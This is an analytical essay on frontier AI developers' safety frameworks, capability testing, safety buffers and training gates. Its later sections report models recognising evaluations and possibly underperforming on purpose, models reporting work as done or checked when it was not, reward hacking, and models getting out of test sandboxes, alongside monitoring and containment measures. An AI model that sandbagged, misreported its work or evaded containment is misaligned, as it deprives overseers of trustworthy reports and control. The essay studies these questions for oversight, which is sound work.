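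In each report, Anthropic must describe how it thinks a catastrophe could happen, the evidence about its models' capabilities and behavior, and the safeguards in place. It must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also say where its practice departed from the previous report and which roadmap goals it missed. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks other developers are already creating, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

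Anthropic must produce an analysis sooner for some models. It must do so when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks, it has 30 days from that determination. Staff may already be using the model throughout that period, so outsiders get a fairly prompt account of the decision to use it but cannot influence that decision.

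External review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. In other cases, Anthropic says it will work towards one. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. They still consider the reports a real improvement because the reports cover internal models and explain why the company went ahead.

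### When rivals release Anthropic from a delay

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the commitment to pause. It describes three scenarios, two of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will reduce overall risk by at least as much as they do, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant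 effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply if Anthropic and two competitors were each a few months from a highly capable model and one of the competitors had weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would have strong protections. This is roughly the situation that people worried about a race have in mind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated that it is free to do so. However, outsiders cannot plan around the possibility of a pause as they could around a commitment to one.

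### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a system at the High level. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

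Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. The bigger change was a new clause under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

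Like the exception in Anthropic's old policy, OpenAI's clause starts with a requirement that the company may relax. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic now takes the opposite approach to future safeguards, promising less at first and adding more if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. In a close race, the two approaches could lead to the same safeguards, but only OpenAI would have to announce that it was making an exception. Anthropic would have to discuss its competitors only if it relied on them in a Risk Report to justify going ahead.

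The Critical level was hypothetical until August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet it for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, already in progress, of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

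OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. On 28 September, it wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and that it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Such a requirement would make the commitment apply earlier, because a company would need evidence of safety to continue training even if no test had indicated danger.

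At the end of November, OpenAI applied a similar idea to the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future* proposed, among other things, that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing beyond successive capability thresholds. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, dismissed the article as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, which would be a limit if someone other than the developer decided what counted as sufficient. But without specified thresholds and a judge, it commits OpenAI to much less than a working if-then rule would.

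### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and pairs them with security measures for model weights and safeguards for deployment. In the first version, if a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company planned either to pause deployment or development or to take other steps, such as more precise testing. This plan left more discretion than Anthropic's pledge to pause.

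The second version, from February 2025, presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar safeguards. Anthropic made much the same change a year later and received more criticism, probably because its commitments had seemed more binding. In September 2025 Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

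Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with frameworks of this type. Many of them had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 companies that signed there, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. These cover practices such as safety testing and data security, but do not name any capability that would require a halt. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published the closest Chinese counterpart to the Western frameworks. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a developer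 should not cross. The framework is a guide for developers in general, so it becomes a commitment about a company's next model only if that company adopts it.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had described the old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without measures to keep risk acceptable. Critics of version 3.0 argue that people took this literally. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic made the commitment look more binding than it was, and they agree that the company failed to correct that impression. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always contained an exception, and by October 2024 that exception covered ordinary competition. Anthropic had also always been able to revise the text.

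I think the criticism is justified with regard to reliance. Anthropic never invoked the exception, which applied only if a rival was passing a threshold, or about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards. In the new policy, it concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen". So it withdrew the promise before the conditions for suspending it had been met. An early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use the same day version 3.0 took effect. This doesn't show that the model prompted the change, but the general commitment to pause was gone by the time staff began using the most capable model Anthropic had built.

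One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change is that thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A company in such doubt can treat the model as past the threshold anyway, which is called precautionary classification. Several developers did this for biological weapons in 2025. The approach works when the extra safeguards are affordable and nearly ready. It is much harder to accept when the next safeguard might take years and the company would have to stop work in the meantime because of an inconclusive test.

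The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to resolve such doubts in its own favour, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund describe this as a perverse incentive. Version 3 attaches lighter consequences to that declaration, so the company has less reason to avoid making it, but the declaration also does less to protect people.

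Anthropic's other reason is that one company cannot provide some of the safeguards alone. Its industry recommendations for the most capable models include security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against theft by states, and they cite the view of Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, that the next level up is not currently possible. Under the original promise, though, a company that could not build a safeguard would stop, so the difficulty of building one is not a sufficient reason to drop the promise. Anthropic also needs to be right that the world would be less safe if it stopped. Its argument is that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and that it would lose its ability to do safety research.

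That claim is plausible when rivals are close and careless. It is weaker when they are far behind, which the appendix allows for, or when a pause would persuade others to act. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending deployment would not get the same reaction. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge this question alone, because it has a commercial interest in continuing.

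Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise to pause and followed through, which it said would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise but used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They worry that other companies will drop their promises too, but without adopting similar reports and a roadmap.

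Anthropic could also have kept a smaller set of unconditional promises. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap, and board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of capability. Such promises fit the argument for early commitment because a company can always keep them, so it has less reason to look for a way out when a training run produces a surprise.

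### How far the law binds a developer to its framework

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

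The law does not specify which abilities should trigger which safeguards, and it does not require a promise to pause. A developer can also choose which document the legal duty applies to. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the legal document and keeps it separate so that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law. The duty to comply therefore does not automatically cover the promises that have drawn the most attention.

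In the legal document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. The document sets three capability tiers for each of three risk areas: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that involve a model getting around oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further at the Critical level by requiring safeguards during development.

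SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, so they would fall outside the definition if he counted compute the way the law does. A company that has trained at least one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates similar duties to publish and follow a framework. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A long delay could cost a frontier developer far more than the fines in either state, so an official finding that it broke its commitments may be the stronger deterrent.

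The EU AI Act goes further on substance by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever they have promised. The accompanying Code of Practice offers one way to show compliance, but providers may choose another. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and implement a framework, to follow its rules on when to assess a model, and to proceed with development or release only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about whether to delay a model. Under the Code, however, the company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to judge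 whether its model meets them.

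## Testing checkpoints during training

Developers test checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots, as well as the finished model, to find out whether a model is approaching a capability threshold while there is still time to act. Because training continues after the test, the model that people eventually use may be more capable than the checkpoint. A reassuring result is therefore only useful if the checkpoint is far enough below the threshold to allow for later improvement.

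### From a saved copy to a test result

Staff first choose which checkpoint to test. One from pretraining gives an earlier warning, while one from late in RL is closer to the finished model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, when a company needs to test depends partly on planned increases in model size and how easily a deployment can be reversed. A run much larger than the last one is a good reason to start testing early.

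The checkpoint then needs preparation, because a model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives and may not follow instructions at all. It would fail many tests for reasons unrelated to its capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. It also required testers to assume that someone might steal the weights or get around the safeguards. Testers therefore had to use helpful-only versions, which lack refusal training, and consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain.

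Automated tests come next because they take few resources to run. OpenAI compares the results with performance levels it sets in advance. It notes that a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new level of risk, but a high score does not establish that it has. A model that answers virology questions well might still be of little use to someone trying to grow a virus.

When a score passes the alarm level, experts take over the testing. Anthropic ran a chemical weapons trial for Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. Seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. In a biological trial, each of five teams had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. Outside experts graded the work from both trials.

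Developers publish little about how long each step takes. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to complete comprehensive testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming capable enough to require both. The following example uses invented durations to show how that month might be spent.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Choose and copy the checkpoint | A few hours |
| Add post-training and tools | 1 week |
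| Run automated tests | 2 days |
| Run expert tests | 2 weeks |
| Analyse the results and decide | 1 week |

Once a company has automated the preparation, it can run the cheap tests on many checkpoints. It cannot run expert tests on as many, because it has to recruit people to take part and have others grade their work. Unless the company pauses the run, the model trains for another month during expert testing, so the decision is based on a version that is a month old.

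### When to test

Anthropic's 2025 policy required comprehensive testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model tested this way. A model qualified if it showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a test at any time.

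Effective compute measures how much larger the old training run would have had to be to match the new model. In the invented scaling law from the forecasting section, the full run ended at a loss of 0.907, and four times as much compute would have reduced that to about 0.869. A new model that reaches 0.869 on the same text has four times the effective compute. It might have used four times as many operations, or twice as many with a recipe that is twice as efficient. Anthropic planned to track this measure on a mix of relevant data, such as code and science, during pretraining, but called this an open research question.

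The measure compares pretrained models, so it leaves out RL. Anthropic had no equivalent for improvements made after pretraining, so it tested at a fixed interval instead, originally every three months. After finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic doubled the interval to six months, because the extra days had allowed better elicitation and it wanted to avoid rushed work. Testing often does trade off against testing well, but six months is a long time. On Anthropic's trend before Mythos Preview, its models gained 6.8 index points in that time.

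A checkpoint result could also limit the run. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. If Anthropic had not yet put ASL-3 security in place for a model that required it, the company would pause any pretraining run that reached the same level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold and six-month triggers, but the 2026 rewrite dropped them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets deadlines for publishing Risk Reports and analyses of individual models, but none of these deadlines requires a test at a particular point in training. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It still tests several snapshots of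 each model and says it bases its final decision on the release candidates and on trends during training.

Google DeepMind's policy changed in much the same way. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. *Version 2.0* replaced those intervals with "regularly".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) ties the timing of assessments to events. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it checks for a material change in capability when a post-training run ends, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability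 tests. Google does another full assessment if the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

Tests tied to post-training suit current models better than tests tied to a multiple of effective compute, because RL can add abilities that the multiple does not reflect. Fixed intervals are useful because people can check whether a company has kept to them. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its policy had set a date. If the policy had said "regularly", nobody could have shown that a test was late. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. They objected to phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

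Under the EU Code of Practice, companies should do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and run lighter tests at trigger points over the model's life. They choose the trigger points themselves, and can define them by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. In a framework written partly to comply with the Code, OpenAI says it may run such tests when, for example, it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Neither example commits OpenAI to test at any particular point in a training run.

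The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities could require an earlier update.

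### Alarm levels and a real alert

An early-warning evaluation has an alarm level set below the capability threshold. Google calls this alarm level an alert threshold. Its second framework defined it as the point at which a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. On that definition, a company that tests less often needs a lower alarm level.

Developers can build in the margin by testing for an easier skill. In 2025 Anthropic had one threshold for models that could automate an entry-level researcher's work and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It considered a model to be below both if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do those tasks, and it would then start testing for the full thresholds.

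Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the model triggered an alert for cyberattack capability. Google gave it hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the test, enough to trigger the alert, but completed none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and kept its protections in place as a precaution.

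An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already triggered the same alert. A later model could solve at most one more challenge in the first set, so Google needed the harder set to measure how close models were to the critical level. Google's current framework allows it to update an alert threshold when a model triggers the alert but remains far from that level. This makes sense when a test has become too easy, but it also lets a company stop an alert from triggering without making anything safer.

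Google's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered it, and Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert, but Google had by then changed its method to focus on the additional real-world harm a model would be expected to cause, so the different result does not mean the newer model was less capable. Gemini 3 Pro scored better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting.

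### How large the safety buffer should be

The safety buffer is the gap between the alarm level and the capability threshold. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need this buffer because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Even if progress were steady, a company would need a buffer to allow for its own delays.

Suppose a model scores just below the alarm level. Nothing happens until the next test, which takes time to run, and only then does the company start to build a safeguard. Its models keep improving throughout. The first test may also have missed some ability that better prompts or tools would have revealed. The buffer has to cover all of this:

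safety buffer = expected progress per month × (test interval + test time + safeguard lead time) + elicitation allowance.

Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 index points a year is about 1.13 points a month. Assume that a company tests every two months, needs one month for the test and two months to build the safeguard, and allows 1 point for elicitation. Then

1.13 × (2 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 6.65, or about 6.7 points.

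If the capability threshold were 170 on the index, the alarm level would be about 163.3. A model just below the alarm level would gain 5.7 points in five months. With another point from better elicitation, it would reach 170 just as the safeguard became ready.

Suppose that progress over those five months is 5.8 points above the trend, as it was with Mythos Preview. The model reaches 175.8, and the buffer is 5.8 points too small. If the whole jump came immediately after the first test, a user with good elicitation would already be slightly past the threshold, and the safeguard would still be five months away.

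The company could add 5.8 points to the buffer to allow for such a jump. The alarm would then go off at about 157.5, 11 months of ordinary progress before the threshold, and the company would often build safeguards long before it needed them. More frequent testing would help less, because even continuous testing would save only the two months between tests, or about 2.3 points.

Safeguards with longer lead times need much larger buffers. The misuse filter in the first section's hypothetical run took five months to build, so it needs a buffer of about 10 points. Stronger security for the weights took nine months and would need 14.6 points, which is more than a year of progress, so developers should start work on it without waiting for an alarm.

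Anthropic's original buffer was a sixfold increase in effective compute. Testing at every fourfold increase would leave a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) for running the test, building the safeguard and any gains from elicitation. The 2025 policy called for informal forecasts of how much a model's results would improve before the next comprehensive test, and described making such forecasts as an open research problem.

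The formula shows which delays matter most, but its results are less precise than they look. Nobody knows what score on a general index marks the point where a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The monthly rate is also based on the trend across released models, and within a single run, a few weeks of RL could raise scores as much as several months of that trend. Staff should therefore also measure how quickly scores change from one checkpoint to the next.

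### How a test can miss an ability

Poor elicitation is the most familiar problem. Some of Anthropic's tests in 2024 did not use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Leaving out best-of-N can make a large difference. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Someone attacking a computer system can often see whether an attempt worked and try again if it failed.

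OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. One reason for caution is that the result depends on the testers' skill. In its trials, Mythos 5 was more useful to people who knew more about the science and about how to get the most from a model. Anthropic took this partly as reassurance, since less skilled users would get worse results. But some attackers are skilled, and better tools could later do some of the work that now requires expertise.

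Google argues that elicitation is less of a concern for AI research because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into using its models for that research than it does itself. It can therefore judge the models partly by how much they speed up its own work. The argument would not apply to biological weapons, because Google is not trying to develop them.

Tests also become too easy. According to Anthropic, recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research. It still reports the results but no longer bases its decision on them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers mainly because staff had used the model extensively and found it well short of that. It supported this with a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in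 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not.

Observations from staff use are more realistic than a short programming test, and they show failures that a score would hide. But Anthropic could collect them only by letting staff use a nearly finished model. They can therefore inform a decision about release, but they come too late to help decide which protections were needed before staff began using the model.

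Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which did not always mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Awareness of being graded increased during training, so a late checkpoint may respond to the same test differently from an early one. A drop in the score could mean that the model had lost an ability, or that it still had the ability but was less likely to use it when tested.

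Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones because a model that fails a test might be either unable or unwilling to do the task. A model that produces a working attack has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, but concluded that this did not significantly affect its findings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

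Finally, a model can change substantially during RL between the tests that the rules require. Developers who test only at the end of a post-training run could discover an ability weeks after it appeared. The most practical remedy is to run automated tests at short intervals throughout RL and have experts ready to start their own tests if a score rises sharply. By that stage the model can usually follow instructions and use tools, so each checkpoint takes less preparation to test than one from pretraining.

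### The version tested and the version released

Because expert tests take so long, developers often run them on a version of the model that they will not release. Two recent reports describe which versions the developers tested.

| Model | Tests on an earlier version | Tests on the final version | Comparison of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Full set of Google's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and external safety tests | General capability tests, multiple-choice science tests and limited further weapons tests | Google found no material change in capability |
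| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Expert red-teaming, weapons trials and automated tests concerning known biological weapons | Automated tests concerning novel weapons, and an exercise on plant disease | Anthropic made no direct comparison but expected similar capabilities |

Test results from one version of a model may not apply to another. Google therefore ran general capability tests on the final version of Gemini 3 Pro and found no material change. It then ran some extra weapons tests as a precaution and did not find enough evidence to justify repeating the full set. This is a reasonable way to avoid weeks of repeated work whenever a model changes slightly. The extra weapons tests matter because general tests can miss a change in one dangerous skill.

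Anthropic had a good reason to use a different version of Mythos 5 in its expert tests, because they needed a helpful-only model. But this version was older than the released model as well as more willing to comply with requests, and Anthropic says only that it expects the relevant capabilities were broadly similar.

The difference hardly affected the outcome for known weapons, because Anthropic treated the model as past that threshold anyway. It could have mattered for novel weapons, because Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below that threshold but close to it, and called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

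Some of the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from tests of the final version. In the plant disease exercise, six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

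Much of the evidence that the model was below the threshold came from the red-teaming and weapons trials, where the earlier version rarely produced original ideas and often failed to challenge a flawed plan. The plant disease exercise also showed weak originality, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on the earlier version. Still, if later training improved the model's originality or judgment, the trials would have understated how close the later version was to the threshold. Running the same automated tests on both versions would have been an easy way to check for such a change.

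## Decision gates before training, internal use and release

A decision gate is a point at which work may not proceed until named people have reviewed specified evidence, so that test results can inform the decision to begin the next stage. A frontier developer can place gates before it starts or continues a training run, before its staff use the model widely, and before it releases the model. Release gates came first. Developers added most of the gates for training and internal use in 2026, and some of those are still closer to guidelines than to rules.

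### Continuing a training run

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines under which a team would write a safety case before it starts or continues any frontier RL run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the case should cover.

Alignment training, the effort to make the model behave as intended, comes first. The team has to show how it reduced the chance that reinforcement learning would teach the model to misbehave. People and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty tasks that could allow reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended work. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.

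The case then covers containment, which matters most if alignment training has failed. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the team has to harden both the sandbox and the research systems that host it. Testers keep attacking these defences to find weaknesses, and the company keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents did. Monitoring matters most if containment has failed too. The monitoring system has to catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff have to respond to priority alerts within a time limit.

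Once the case is written, a second person looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

Letting any one reviewer veto a run is safer than a majority vote, but the advantage shrinks when reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If a case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of noticing it, a majority vote would stop the run half the time, while individual vetoes would stop it 87.5% of the time. Real reviewers are much less independent. They work for the same company, read the same document and know the same release schedule, so they may well miss the same flaw.

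The guidelines also make the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Approval can lapse if someone finds a new vulnerability that undermines the safety case, and the company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once.

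OpenAI had given an example of "not yet" a month before. In August it put its largest planned RL run on hold and did smaller-scale training and evaluations instead, to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. OpenAI set no date for the decision and named no result that would allow the run to start. It could therefore respond to whatever it found, but if the run later went ahead, outsiders would not be able to tell whether OpenAI had collected enough evidence or had lost patience.

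The same announcement described a much faster gate for runs already in progress. When monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September guidelines add an automatic pause for alerts that nobody acknowledges in time, for example because an engineer is asleep. OpenAI still depends on people to stop the work when they have seen an alarm but cannot explain it, which is the more worrying situation.

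### Is it really a safety case?

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", mainly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. A safety case for an aircraft part can be based on known physics and years of service by similar parts, whereas one for an RL run has to cover a model that the run has not finished making. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them within weeks. A team could therefore produce all the required documents before anyone had settled how strong the argument needs to be.

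In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) accept that frontier AI should have safety cases but think that AI researchers use the term and leave out most of the method. In industries like Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced safety cases in 1965, engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and change the design to bring the risk below that level.

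Developers typically write an AI safety case after development and argue that the system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Tests, such as simulated bird strikes, are only one part of the argument for an engine's safety. If a team writes its case at the end, it may only serve to approve a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

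*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as development. OpenAI's guidelines turn this proposal into a procedure. They also partly answer the engineers' objection, because a team has to improve its data, sandbox and monitoring to make its case.

But the gate applies to RL, and by then the company has already made important choices, such as whether to remove dangerous biological material from the pretraining data or reject a network design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals for separate safety cases at different stages because decisions made at one stage affect the risks at another.

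In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that people are losing the ability to monitor frontier models through their written reasoning, and ask companies not to go ahead with developments that would reduce it further. If, before pretraining, a company chose a model design that made this monitoring harder, the monitoring part of its RL safety case would be weak from the start. Reviewers could still refuse the RL run, but the company would already have spent a great deal on the model.

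Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that better engineering practice would be enough. Safety engineers first define the boundaries of the system they are responsible for, then specify the conditions in which their safety argument applies. They usually consider the system's intended use rather than attacks on it. Long argues that anyone applying this approach to a highly capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific problems.

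During an RL run, a model may get past the restrictions that define its operating conditions, and the safety case then no longer describes the model's actual situation. The maker of a lift does not face this difficulty when specifying a maximum load, because a lift does not act to get around its limits.

Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic about existing methods. Their advice seems most useful for containment and monitoring, which are engineered systems whose parts staff can inspect and attack. Long's doubts apply most strongly to claims about how the model will behave in new situations. Reviewers at a training gate should probably give more weight to evidence that a model cannot reach anything important than to evidence that it would not try.

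### Whether objections count

A dissent report can improve a decision only if the company is willing to change its schedule. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes e-mails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's models got out of their test environments. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Under the September guidelines, such a concern could go into a dissent report and would require an answer, but there would still be a release date to meet.

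David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the problem is the company's culture rather than a missing rule. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he resigned and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, arguing that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

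The October dismissals raised a related problem. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. The three researchers deny that they broke the company's rules, and their letter gives only their side of the dispute. Their more general argument, which does not depend on who was right, is that employees who cannot tell what conduct will get them dismissed may stop raising concerns. Reviewers could then learn very little from an empty dissent report.

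Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with protection against retaliation. Such a policy helps when the company breaks a rule, but it may not help an employee who thinks the company followed its rules and made a bad decision.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic therefore set aside 24 hours to review the model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had held such a review. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems when staff used it on them. Anthropic judged the review successful and gave staff access to an early version in February.

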